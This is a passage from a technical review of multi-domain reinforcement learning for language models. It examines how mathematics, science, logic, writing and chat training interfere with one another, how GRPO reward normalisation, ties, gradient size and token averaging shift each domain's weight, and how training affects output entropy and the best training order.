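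The drop in the science score may reflect little change in the model's knowledge of science. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing should give about 25%, but the untrained model scored only 8% to 11%, probably because it often failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read. Much of the improvement from science training could therefore have come from learning to answer in the expected form, and later mathematics training could have undone this. The science model's score fell to 25.4%, close to the 19.6% reached by a model trained only on mathematics.

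This would also help explain why mathematics training had such a different effect in *To Mix or To Merge*, where it raised the GPQA-Diamond score by 15.8 points. That model had already learned from millions of examples how to lay out its answers. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies used different data and *To Mix or To Merge* did not train on mathematics after science. Without prior fine-tuning, mathematics gave the smallest science gain of the four domains. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026), which proposes a way to choose domains during training, likewise found mathematics among the domains that helped others least.

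Science and logic conflicted whichever was trained first. The logic score was 88.1 after training on logic alone, 83.0 when science followed and 80.5 when science came first. Mixing the two domains in one run avoided this loss and improved performance in both. When Yang and colleagues mixed mathematics, science and logic, the model scored 95.4 on logic. Training on science, then mathematics, then logic gave only 63.8, although logic came last.

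However, the logic baseline is uncertain. These comparisons use 88.1, but the paper also reports an accuracy of 97.7 at the end of a logic-only run. Against 97.7, the mixed model's 95.4 would be a small loss rather than a gain. The difference between 95.4 and 63.8 does not depend on either baseline, so the evidence that the training schedule matters is stronger than the evidence that mixing beats specialisation.

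### Question answering compared with writing

The four-stage run by Ding and colleagues provides the most direct comparison between a checkable domain and writing. In that run, question answering fell between mathematics and writing. The questions came from SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines, and the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, as in mathematics.

The mathematics score fell from 66.49 to 59.90 during the question-answering stage, with drops of 2.9 to 9.0 points across all five test sets. This removed almost all of the 6.86 points gained in the mathematics stage. The writing stage then lowered the score by another 2.24 points. In this run, question answering, which has checkable answers, lowered the mathematics score about three times as much as writing, which has judged rewards.

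The stages differed in length, which accounts for part of the gap. The selected checkpoints came after 300 steps of question answering and 135 steps of writing, with the same number of prompts per step. That is a loss of 2.2 points per 100 steps of question answering and 1.7 per 100 steps of writing. This correction is rough because losses may not accumulate at a constant rate, but it makes the two domains look much more alike.

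The order of the domains was also fixed, and whichever domain comes straight after a newly learned skill may disturb it most. Question answering came straight after the model had improved at mathematics, and most of that improvement had gone by the time writing began. *CARE-RL* (2026) shows a similar pattern. It trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following, then chat, then mathematics. The instruction-following score fell from 38.6 to 36.9 during the chat stage, then only to 36.7 during the mathematics stage. In this case, the more open-ended domain, chat, came first and caused most of the loss.

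Ding and colleagues' shorter run counts against this explanation. It went directly from mathematics to writing, which put writing in the position that question answering had held. Writing did less harm than question answering had, with no loss in mathematics. But that run had no code stage, and its writing stage was less than half as long as the question-answering stage, so the comparison is not properly matched.

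Question answering also had a smaller effect on another model. When Ding and colleagues trained Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small Microsoft model, on mathematics and then question answering, its mathematics score fell by only 0.58 points, from 48.14 to 47.56. The second stage lasted 390 steps, longer than in the Qwen run, so too little training does not explain the smaller drop.

Reversing the order on Qwen largely avoided the problem. After training on question answering and then mathematics, the model scored 65.33 in mathematics, against the expert's 66.84, and 63.00 in question answering, against the expert's 63.31. Yang and colleagues' model, by contrast, did better when mathematics came before science questions. The domains are not identical, but the difference suggests that the harmful order depends on the starting model and the training set-up as well as on the subjects.

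These results show that domains can interfere with each other even when their answers are checkable. Subjectivity may still be harmful, because writing could damage mathematics for a different reason than question answering does. But several other differences between domains could produce losses of this size, and writing usually differs from mathematics in the same ways.

### Causes that do not involve subjectivity

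*Answer format.* A scoring program must find the final answer before checking it. Training on one domain can teach a model to lay out answers in a way that another domain's scoring program does not recognise, which lowers the score even if the reasoning is still correct. Scores can also depend heavily on the prompt template, the standard text placed around each question. Li, Pan and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned model on knights-and-knaves puzzles, and the same trained model scored 73.2 on MATH500 with the template used in training and 1.8 with Qwen's usual template. Few of the losses described above are nearly that large, so an experimenter should rule out formatting before concluding that a model has lost a skill.

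*Response length.* Competition mathematics often needs a long derivation, while a factual question may need only a few lines. If short answers earn as much reward as long ones, training on factual questions can teach a model to stop reasoning sooner, which would hurt it on hard mathematics. Length could also explain why, in Ding and colleagues' results, training on question answering raised the mathematics score when it started from the original model but lowered it when it followed the mathematics stage. Shorter answers would have helped the original model if it was hitting the token limit, but after the mathematics stage they could have left out useful steps. Without measurements of answer length, this is a conjecture.

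A very hard domain gives the model few successes to learn from. Li, Pan and colleagues trained their base model on grid puzzles and rewarded it only when every cell was correct. Training collapsed, and the MATH500 score fell from 56.4 to 41.8. When they gave partial credit based on the share of correct cells, training on the same puzzles raised the MATH500 score to 69.0.

Groups without a success contribute nothing to a GRPO update, and rare successes get large advantages, so training with the all-or-nothing reward may have depended on a few answers, some of them lucky guesses. The domain and its correct answers stayed the same, so the difference in harm must have come from the reward or from how long each run lasted.

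Mathematics mostly rewards working out an answer from the question, while factual questions often reward remembering something learned in pretraining. Training on recall could lead a model to give a familiar answer when it should derive one, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the mathematics expert did better than the science expert on GPQA-Diamond, and the researchers suggest that the benchmark depends more on reasoning and calculation than on scientific knowledge. Ding and colleagues argue more specifically that question answering harms mathematics because the two domains rely on many of the same neurons.

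## How do the scale and noise of a reward change its influence on the model?

In a joint run, a domain can have more or less influence on the model than its share of the prompts suggests. With GRPO, its influence depends on how often the answers to a prompt receive different scores, how accurately the scores rank the answers, and how long the answers are. The scale of the scores usually makes no difference. This is as true for algebra as for fiction, and mostly follows from how GRPO calculates the update.

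### Small differences count in full

Suppose a judge gives four stories 0.70 and four others 0.72. The mean is 0.71 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are −1 and +1. A mathematics group with four right and four wrong answers has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, which gives the same advantages. A 0.02 gap that few readers would notice therefore counts as much as the gap between a right and a wrong answer.

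More generally, multiplying every reward in a group by a positive number $c$ and adding $b$ leaves the advantages unchanged:

$$\frac{(c\,r_i+b)-(c\,\bar r+b)}{c\,\sigma}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. A judge that marks out of 100 has no more influence than one that marks out of 1. Programs add a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero, but this only matters when $\sigma$ is about as small as the constant.

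Scale matters when training adds together several rewards for the same prompt. Suppose a story gets a judge's score from 0 to 10, plus one point for staying within a word limit. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 2 and half the stories meet the limit, the total has a standard deviation of about 2.06. Meeting the limit then raises a story's advantage by 0.49. If the limit were the only reward, meeting it would raise the advantage by 2, from −1 to +1.

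*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) addresses a version of this problem in which large, correlated rewards dominate the standard deviation. It replaces the standard deviation with a divisor based on the correlations between the rewards, which do not depend on scale. The total reward stays the same, so a large component still has the most influence on which answers rank above average.

### Ties remove prompts from the update

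With a binary reward, a group ties and drops out of the update whenever its answers are all right or all wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability $s$, the chance that $G$ answers include at least one of each is

$$1-s^G-(1-s)^G$$

With eight answers per group and a 90% success rate, only about 57% of groups ($1-0.43=0.57$) contain both correct and incorrect answers and so provide a learning signal. This share is 99% at a 50% success rate and 8% at a 99% success rate.

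A judge with a continuous scale almost never gives eight answers exactly the same score, so almost every writing prompt contributes to the update. A mathematics prompt contributes only if the model gets some of its eight answers right and others wrong. In a batch with 64 mathematics and 64 writing prompts, if the model solves every mathematics problem 90% of the time, about 36 mathematics prompts contribute, and writing prompts make up 64% of those that contribute. At a success rate of 99%, about five mathematics prompts contribute, and the writing share rises to 93%. As the model gets better at mathematics, the update therefore shifts towards writing even though the mix of prompts has not changed.

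Real datasets contain both easy and hard problems, but ties are still common. *GoLongRL* (Lv, Mei et al., 2026) trained models on nine kinds of long-document task. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 solved about 31% of the samples on every attempt and 11% on none. With a binary reward, the model would have learned nothing from those 42%.

The number of possible scores also matters, and it differs among judged rewards. Cai and colleagues' chat reward is continuous, so chat probably had more influence in their joint runs than the 1:1 mix suggests. The writing judges in *Omni-Thinker* and in Ding and colleagues' study return only three values. If 90% of a model's stories earn the top value, about 43% of its groups tie, as in mathematics.

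According to *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), groups of answers that are all correct or all wrong shrink the batch's gradient and make it more sensitive to noise. A common remedy comes from *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO. It leaves out these groups and draws new prompts until the batch is full.

With several tasks, however, the refilled batch favours tasks whose answers tie less often. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Multi-Task GRPO* when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on three kinds of puzzle with checkable answers. Answers to ARC puzzles, which require inferring a rule from examples, tied much more often than answers to logic grids, so ARC puzzles made up less of the training batches than intended.

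Ramesh and colleagues address this by setting a target number of prompts for each task after removing the ties, then drawing more until the batch meets the targets or the sampling budget runs out. On easy, medium and hard versions of the three puzzles, their full method raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 percentage points over GRPO and 6 over DAPO. The method also gives more weight to tasks that are doing badly, so these gains don't show how much the sampler contributed. They used only verifiable rewards and leave other kinds as an open problem.

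### Random error and consistent bias

A judge's score can differ from the quality it is supposed to measure. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write the reward as $r_i=f_i+\varepsilon_i$, where $f_i$ is the answer's true quality and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. Suppose that among the answers to one prompt, quality has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the error, which is unrelated to quality, has one of 0.10. The correlation between score and quality is then

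$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{0.05^2+0.10^2}}\approx 0.45$$

GRPO divides by the total spread of the scores, including the spread caused by noise, so the advantages keep their usual size even though only 20% of their variance now reflects quality. The update therefore gives this group as much weight as a mathematics group whose scores are exactly right.

Removing the division can help by changing how much weight each group gets. It doesn't improve the ranking within a group, because dividing every score by the same number leaves their order and their correlation with quality unchanged. Suppose a second writing prompt has the same judge error but a quality spread of 0.30, so its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with quality. With the division, both prompts get equal weight. Without it, the typical advantage is about 2.8 times larger for the second prompt, so the model learns more from the prompt with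 the more reliable ranking.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested removing the division on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 WildChat prompts and a reward model with continuous scores. The win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, which a language model grades, rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, though the error ranges overlap slightly. When training also rewarded varied answers, removing the division lowered the win rate from 69.7% to 68.8%, although scores on another benchmark rose. In separate runs on mathematics with binary rewards, the division made little difference.

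These results fit the noise explanation but do not establish it. Removing the division also changes the overall size of the updates, which could affect performance on its own. Because each run trained on a single domain, the experiment can't show whether a noisy writing reward harms performance in mathematics.

Random error partly averages out over many answers. In the first example above, the error is twice as large as the differences in quality. Over 100 answers with independent errors, the effect of quality grows in proportion to the number of answers, but the error grows only with the square root of that number, so it ends up about a fifth as large as the effect of quality. The remaining error still changes parameters that the model also uses for mathematics, though this calculation doesn't show whether that would noticeably lower its mathematics scores.

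A consistent bias does not average out. A second judge might have no random error but add 0.05 to the scores of the longer half of the stories and subtract 0.05 from those of the shorter half. If length is unrelated to quality, its scores correlate with quality at 0.71, compared with 0.45 for the noisy judge. The biased judge is therefore more accurate on any one prompt, but it rewards length as strongly as quality, so over hundreds of steps the model learns to write longer stories. How well a judge's scores correlate with human ratings is thus a poor guide to the harm the judge may do in training.

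*A Long Way to Go* (2023) found such a bias in reward models trained on human preferences. The models had almost no confidence in their rankings of most training examples. Their strong predictions, including wrong ones, tended to correlate with length.

A bias like this could affect mathematics if the habit carries over. A preference for longer answers might even help with hard problems, while a preference for confident prose might make the model check its work less. Rewards for subjective tasks may be more prone to noise and bias, because readers who disagree give a reward model less consistent training examples. But rewards for checkable tasks can also be noisy or biased. A scoring program that sometimes fails to read a correct answer adds random error, and one that accepts only a particular layout adds a bias.

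### Longer answers

Mathematics answers can be much longer than stories, so the way the program averages over tokens also affects each domain's weight. Suppose a proof has 4,000 tokens and a story has 500, both with an advantage of +1. Standard GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, so the two answers have equal total weight, but each story token counts eight times as much as each proof token. If the program instead averages over all 4,500 tokens together, every token counts equally and the proof gets 89% of the weight.

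The divisor therefore matters when answers are longer in one domain than in another. The table shows a case in which every mathematics answer has 4,000 tokens, every story has 500, and both domains have the same number of prompts and the same advantages.

| What the program divides by | Mathematics prompt compared with story prompt | Mathematics token compared with story token |
|---|---|---|
| The answer's own length | Equal | One eighth |
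| All tokens in the prompt's group | Equal | One eighth |
| All tokens in the batch | 8 times | Equal |
| A fixed constant | 8 times | Equal |

The formula in *DAPO* divides by the number of tokens in one prompt's group, as in the second row, although people often describe the method as averaging per token. This gives longer answers more weight than shorter ones in the same group, but it doesn't favour mathematics over writing. An implementation that divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch would favour mathematics.

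*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that, within a domain, dividing by each answer's own length also reinforces short correct answers more strongly per token and penalises long wrong answers less, so wrong answers tend to grow longer. The paper proposes Dr. GRPO, which divides by a fixed constant instead and drops the division by the standard deviation. Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on school competition mathematics, produced much shorter wrong answers with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO.

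How much this bias matters seems to depend on the model. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it has little effect in GRPO because the contributions of good and bad answers roughly balance. But *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that dividing by each answer's length made training unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose answers to the same prompt varied widely in length. Training was stable on a similar-sized model that had already learned to write long chains of reasoning.

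### Gradient size and learning gains

Answers with equal advantages can still change the model by different amounts. Each answer's gradient is its advantage multiplied by the gradient of its log-probability, which can be larger for some tasks than for others. The gradients of different prompts can also reinforce or cancel each other.

Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, measured these differences in two sets of tasks. One combined programming-contest code, the Countdown number puzzle, competition mathematics from the MATH dataset, and financial questions about tables and text. The other used three mathematics datasets: basic arithmetic, MATH, and the harder DeepScaleR. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO, sampling the tasks in each set equally often.

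Measuring a task's gradient takes some care because random variation between answers makes it look larger than it is. For a batch of $B$ independent samples with true average gradient $g$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the measured gradient $\hat g$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g\rVert^2=\lVert g\rVert^2+\frac{1}{B}\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)$$

The second term is the error from random variation. To remove it, Wu and colleagues split each batch in half and took the dot product of the two halves' gradients, whose random errors are independent. To save computation, they measured gradients only in the last attention block, one of the model's repeated layers. They also checked the first and middle blocks of Qwen2.5-3B and found the same pattern.

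On Qwen2.5-7B, the squared gradient for code was up to 15 times that for MATH. In the second set, the squared gradient for arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the other tasks. The gradients themselves therefore differed by factors of up to about 3.9 and 5.7, the square roots of those figures. Because all the tasks shared one learning rate, arithmetic in effect had a learning rate up to 5.7 times that of the others.

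Wu and colleagues found that larger gradients didn't lead to larger improvements. They measured learning gain as the average reward over a window of training steps minus the average over the previous window. Code had one of the lowest gains in the first set despite its large gradients, and arithmetic had the lowest gain in the second half of training.

Sampling tasks more often when their gradients were larger reduced average accuracy in five of six comparisons with equal sampling. The largest drop was on Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics tasks, where the average fell from 69.7% to 66.0% and accuracy on DeepScaleR fell from 41.4% to 34.2%. On Qwen2.5-3B, however, the mathematics average rose from 63.3% to 64.2%. The results show that gradient size is an unreliable guide to where training will help, but they don't show that training on large-gradient tasks is always harmful.

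In Wu and colleagues' study, larger advantages went with larger gradients within a task, but across tasks the same average advantage could produce gradients of very different sizes. *PAC* (2026), which presents a method for choosing how much to train on each task, argues that advantages largely explain differences in update size if the gradients of the answers' log-probabilities vary smoothly across tasks. That condition does not seem to hold for the tasks Wu and colleagues studied.

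Reward levels and prompt and response lengths did not explain the pattern either, so Wu and colleagues attribute it to inherent differences between the tasks. Prompt similarity may be one such difference. Basic arithmetic problems resemble each other, so their gradients could add up, while the gradients of more varied competition problems could partly cancel. The study did not test this explanation.

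The reward may also have contributed. It was 0 for an answer in the wrong format, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 1 for a correct one. After normalisation, a group with no correct answers can still produce full-sized advantages for formatting alone. Because every prompt asks for the same format, the resulting gradients are likely to point in similar directions.

All these rewards came from fixed rules, so a large imbalance between tasks can arise without subjective rewards. The study included no writing task, and it is not known whether fiction tends to produce larger or smaller gradients than mathematics. The study also did not test whether equalising the gradients would improve the results.

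### Normalising each domain separately

The problem of uneven scales is older than language models. Atari games award points on very different scales, so early deep-learning agents clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. A later method, PopArt, used separate running statistics for each game to rescale what the agent learned to predict. Computer vision researchers had a similar problem with gradients, and in 2018 they introduced GradNorm to balance gradient sizes across tasks.

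In GRPO, the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards does the rescaling. Removing it, as Dr. GRPO does, stops tiny differences from counting in full, but it makes the reward's scale matter again. Lv and colleagues propose a compromise. They still subtract each prompt's own mean, but divide by a typical standard deviation for the whole task:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_{\text{task}}},\qquad \sigma_{\text{task}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N}\sigma_u^2}$$

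where $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation for prompt $u$ and $N$ is the number of prompts from that task. The next table applies the three rules to four invented prompts, treating mathematics and writing as separate tasks. Each figure is the root-mean-square advantage, a measure of typical size that ignores the sign.

| Prompt | Reward spread | Divide by prompt's spread | No division | Divide by domain's spread |
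|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, four of eight right | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.18 |
| Mathematics, one of eight right | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Stories with larger differences | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.39 |
| Stories with tiny differences | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

Without division, mathematics dominates and the model learns little from the stories. If the judge marked out of 100 instead of 1, the stories would dominate. Normalising by domain gives the two domains similar weight while still reducing the influence of stories that barely differ.

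Lv and colleagues compared the rules on their nine tasks, whose rewards include exact matching, ranking quality and word overlap with a reference summary. They calculated the average absolute advantage for each task, then the coefficient of variation across tasks (the standard deviation divided by the mean). It was 0.54 without division, 0.34 with standard GRPO and 0.18 with task-level normalisation, so the new rule made the average absolute advantages most even across tasks.

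The effect on performance was small. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, the average over six long-document benchmarks rose from 62.2 with GRPO to 63.0 with the full method, and almost all the net gain came from one benchmark. The full method also reweights prompts by difficulty, so the gain can't be attributed to normalisation alone. Two of the four settings tested for the difficulty estimate gave averages of 61.3 and 61.5, below standard GRPO.

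Task-level normalisation partly compensates for ties. As the formula is written, a tied prompt adds zero to the sum but still counts in $N$, which lowers $\sigma_{\text{task}}$ and enlarges the advantages of the remaining prompts. If 57% of mathematics groups are informative, their advantages grow by a factor of about 1.3. If only 8% are informative, the factor is about 3.6, and a few problems provide all of the domain's training signal.

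The rule also works poorly for rare tasks. Summaries made up only 0.5% of the full dataset, or less than one prompt per batch of 128 on average. If the program estimates $\sigma_{\text{task}}$ from the current batch and that batch contains only one summary prompt, the rule is the same as standard GRPO for that prompt.

Another option is to divide every advantage by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as REINFORCE++ does according to *Part I*. This division does not change the domains' relative weights. Subtracting the batch's mean reward as well would be worse. If a batch has equal numbers of mathematics answers and stories, and their average rewards are 0.3 and 0.7, the batch mean is 0.5, so stories scored 0.70 and 0.72 would both count as better than average.

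*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues for keeping the division by each prompt's own reward spread. In its simplified model of training, the division speeds up learning under certain conditions, and the benefit should be greatest while the prompts differ widely. The theory assumes exact gradients, so it does not settle what happens when a judge's scores are noisy.

Normalising by domain cannot remove noise or bias. If a judge is unreliable on every writing prompt, normalisation still scales its scores up to the same typical size as accurate mathematics rewards. It also equalises advantages but not gradients, so it would probably leave much of the imbalance that Wu and colleagues measured.

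## Do creative and precise tasks push the randomness of outputs in opposite directions?

In two studies, training on mathematics made the model's next-token choices less random, while training on writing or general chat made them more random. But in a third study, training on creative writing made the choices less random under all three rewards for which the researchers measured randomness. So whether a creative task increases randomness also depends on the reward and the training settings.

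Li and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both use the opposite directions to explain interference, but they recommend opposite training orders.

### How randomness could spread between domains

A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, so GRPO keeps raising the probability of the few solutions that reach it, and entropy falls. A story can continue in many acceptable ways, so training on stories may spread probability over more of them. Forking tokens are the points where an answer could go in several directions, such as introducing a new character or finishing the scene. Li and colleagues expect stories to contain more forking tokens than derivations do, but they have not tested this.

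To affect mathematics, training on stories has to change something that both domains use. Li and colleagues suggest the final layer, which gives every token $v$ in the vocabulary a score $z_v$. The program then picks token $v$ with probability

$$p_v=\frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u\exp(z_u/T)}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that is usually 1 during training. Multiplying the final layer's weights by $\lambda$ multiplies every score by $\lambda$, which has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.83$, the model behaves as if the temperature were 1.2, whether the prompt asks for a sonnet or a proof.

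A small increase in sampling temperature can matter in a long derivation. Suppose that at each of 100 steps, the model gives the right token a probability of 99% and one wrong token 1%. At a temperature of 1, it gets all 100 steps right 37% of the time. At 1.2, the right token's probability falls to 97.9%, and the chance of getting every step right falls to 12%.

Rescaling the temperature does not change which token is most probable. If training on writing harmed math performance only in this way, the loss would disappear when the model always picks its most probable token (a temperature of zero). Any loss that remained would need another explanation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not directly measured whether training rescales the model's temperature.

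### Entropy across four domains

Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each of their four domains and measured how its entropy changed on all four. Their printed formula divides the new entropy on domain $j$ by the starting entropy on domain $i$, the one used for training. That compares two different domains, so the intended formula is almost certainly

$$H_{ij}=\frac{\mathcal{E}(\theta_i,j)}{\mathcal{E}(\theta_0,j)}-1$$

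where $\theta_0$ is the starting model and $\theta_i$ the model after training on domain $i$.

If the starting entropy is 0.3 on mathematics and 1.0 on stories, and mathematics training lowers story entropy to 0.8, the corrected formula gives a fall of 20%, but the printed one gives a rise of 167%. If stories do start with higher entropy, the printed formula would tend to hide the pattern that Li and colleagues report, so the mistake is probably just a misprint.

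Training on mathematics or code lowered entropy on every domain, and training on writing raised it. The size of the change depended mainly on the training domain, less on the test domain, and not on how much the two overlapped. This fits a general change in randomness better than a transfer of particular skills.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports similar carry-over. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems also lowered entropy on prompts from other domains, though less than on mathematics prompts.

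The measure averages over answers written by the model under test. If training leads the model to write fewer equations and more description, average entropy could rise even if entropy on any particular equation does not. Measuring both models on the same fixed texts would show whether entropy changes when the content stays the same.

### Changing the temperature directly

Li and colleagues then changed the sampling temperature during training, keeping the task and reward the same. They trained on question answering at a higher temperature to imitate a model that had already trained on writing, and they trained on writing at a lower temperature to imitate a model that had already trained on precise tasks. They tested the models at a temperature of zero.

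| Training | Mathematics | Code | Question answering | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 29.6 | 41.5 | 74.2 |
| Question answering, temperature 1.0 | 55.1 | 30.4 | 51.4 | 63.0 |
| Question answering, temperature 1.2 | 54.8 | 26.6 | 13.9 | 66.7 |
| Writing, temperature 1.0 | 55.6 | 30.1 | 42.0 | 78.3 |
| Writing, temperature 0.1 | 57.8 | 27.4 | 44.9 | 82.5 |

Training on question answering at a temperature of 1.2 left the model far worse at it than before training. The tests always used the most probable token, so the drop can't come from random choices during the test and must come from a difference in what the model learned.

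What the model learned is less clear. Its mathematics score hardly changed, so it had not broken down completely. It may have learned to reword its answers, which would lower its question-answering score because that reward required an exact match with the reference text. Counting near-matches among the answers marked wrong would test this.

The gain in writing is weaker evidence, because 4.2 points is less than the value of one test question. It still suggests that a model can learn to write well without sampling very varied stories during training, since the 16 stories for each prompt were probably almost identical at a temperature of 0.1.

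The experiment shows that randomness during training can affect what a model learns, even when the task and reward stay the same, but it doesn't show that training on writing creates a similar amount of randomness. The temperature stayed at 1.2 for the whole run, whereas a model that had gained entropy from writing could lose it as question-answering training continued. Li and colleagues also didn't match the temperatures to the entropy changes they had measured.

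The effects on other domains don't follow a simple rule either. The code score fell both when question-answering training used a higher temperature and when writing training used a lower one.

### Chat training after mathematics

In Cai and colleagues' two-stage runs on Qwen2.5-7B, entropy usually fell during mathematics training and rose during chat training. A model trained on mathematics first also had lower entropy on chat prompts than a model trained on chat alone.

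They call the consequence "reasoning rigidity", meaning that the first stage of training limits what the model can gain in the second. A model trained on mathematics and then chat averaged 38.3 on chat, compared with 47.9 for one trained on chat alone. Training on chat first limited later gains in mathematics less. The model trained in that order scored 60.4 in mathematics, 0.9 points below the mathematics expert. The paper's text gives this gap as 1.3 points, but its table lists 1.3 as the gap for the opposite order.

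Some of the low entropy may come from the drift penalty, which kept the model close to the mathematics model during the chat stage, when the mathematics model's entropy was already low. A chat-only run is not held close to that model. Repeating the chat stage without the penalty would show how much of the low entropy comes from the mathematics training itself.

The separate chat tests also show little sign that low entropy harmed creative writing. The model trained on mathematics and then chat scored 43.9 for fiction, compared with 41.7 for the model trained on chat alone. It did worse than the chat-only model on WildBench and AlpacaEval, the two tests of general requests.

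### The dispute over training order

Li and colleagues recommend training on precise tasks first and writing last, so that the extra entropy from writing can't disrupt training on precise tasks. Cai and colleagues recommend starting with chat, because a model with higher entropy tries more varied solutions when it later trains on mathematics. Both arguments are plausible, so choosing between the two orders requires comparing their results.

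The results from Cai and colleagues don't clearly favour starting with chat:

| Model and order | Mathematics | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics then chat | 60.0 | 35.7 | 35.4 | 43.9 |
| Qwen, chat then mathematics | 60.4 | 36.0 | 46.8 | 40.1 |
| Llama, mathematics then chat | 32.1 | 25.7 | 29.0 | 38.3 |
| Llama, chat then mathematics | 36.0 | −35.0 | 6.5 | 28.3 |

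On Qwen, almost all of the advantage of starting with chat comes from AlpacaEval. On Llama, starting with chat led to a collapse on both general chat tests. On both models, mathematics and fiction scores were each higher when training in that domain came last. Ordinary forgetting of the earlier stage could explain this without any role for entropy. The fiction results agree with the advice from Li and colleagues to leave writing until the end.

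Adding instruction following as a third stage strengthened the case for starting with chat. Qwen scored 59.9 in mathematics when trained on chat, then mathematics, then instruction following, but 0.9 when mathematics came before chat. The model trained on mathematics before chat did better than the other on general knowledge and logic, so its near-zero mathematics score may reflect answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

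Li and colleagues' results provide even less evidence about where writing should go. They tested four complete sequences, and only the successful one put mathematics before question answering. Their own predictions, calculated from the single-domain runs, depend heavily on that order. With code first and writing last, moving question answering ahead of mathematics lowers the predicted question-answering score from 51.9 to 39.5. By contrast, with code first and question answering last, swapping mathematics and writing changes the predicted mathematics score by only 0.1 points and the writing score by 2.3.

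On validation data, the same method rated another order (code, writing, mathematics, question answering) slightly higher than the one Li and colleagues recommend. They rejected the higher-rated order because of their entropy argument. Since they partly relied on the hypothesis to choose their order, its success can't count as independent support for the hypothesis.

The studies also differ in their starting models, reward scales, drift penalties and share of fiction, and any of these could change which order works best. In particular, Cai and colleagues used base models, which still had to learn to hold a conversation. A fair test would run both orders with the same model, data and reward, and report fiction separately from other chat.

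*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) found that models that kept their entropy during training remained better able to learn in new environments. This outside evidence gives some support to the reasoning behind starting with chat, but it is a reason to preserve entropy in the first stage, which is possible without training on chat.

Entropy can't be the only reason that the order of training matters. The science model that Yang and colleagues trained lost much of its science skill during later training on mathematics, but kept most of it during training on logic or puzzles, which also have checkable answers. If training on checkable answers generally lowers entropy, the direction of the change doesn't explain why only mathematics caused such a large loss.

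### Creative training that reduces variety

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used different judged rewards to train Qwen3-4B to write short fiction. With a reward that scored each story against a fixed rubric, entropy fell to 0.73 times its starting value by the end of training. Models trained this way repeated phrases more, and a few of their stories contained stray words in other languages.

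The main method, which compares stories in pairs and adds a new criterion every 100 steps, kept entropy at 0.93 times its starting value. When criteria were not added gradually, pairwise comparison reduced entropy to 0.83 times its starting value within 300 steps. Entropy fell in every version, by an amount that varied with the reward.

The method of comparison may explain part of the difference. With a fixed scale, all the stories can eventually score near the top, leaving little signal to learn from. A pairwise reward avoids this because every win for one story is a loss for another, so the average win rate in a group is always 0.5, however good the stories become. The runs are not perfectly matched, since Motwani and colleagues tuned the learning rate for the fixed rubric but used a default value for their own method.

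Theory also suggests that judged rewards can narrow creative output. Suppose a model can write only two stories, which a judge scores 0.71 and 0.70. If it writes the first with probability $q$, its expected reward is $0.70+0.01q$, which is highest when it always writes the first. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward causes this narrowing, and would do so even if the reward had no faults. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) likewise describes models settling on a few high-reward answers while equally valid ones disappear.

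By this argument, a continuous judge could narrow output more than a binary check. A binary check gives every correct solution the same reward, whereas a continuous judge nearly always scores one story above the rest. Many stories can tie for the top score under the three-level reward that Li and colleagues used, which may be why writing did not lower entropy in their study. But Cai and colleagues saw entropy rise with a continuous reward, so the number of reward levels can't be the whole explanation.

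Entropy is also an imperfect measure of creative variety, because a model can use more varied language to tell much the same story. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model. They compared the meanings of the texts to estimate how many distinct stories each set contained. The base model produced about 6.9 per prompt, and the two fully trained versions about 2.6. In one of those versions, variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on their scale while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

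Reinforcement learning caused little of this loss of variety. Averaged over 15 tasks, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's variety of meaning in one version and 38% in the other. Training directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers removed another 23% in the second version. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then changed variety by only 4 or 5 percentage points, raising it in one version and lowering it in the other.

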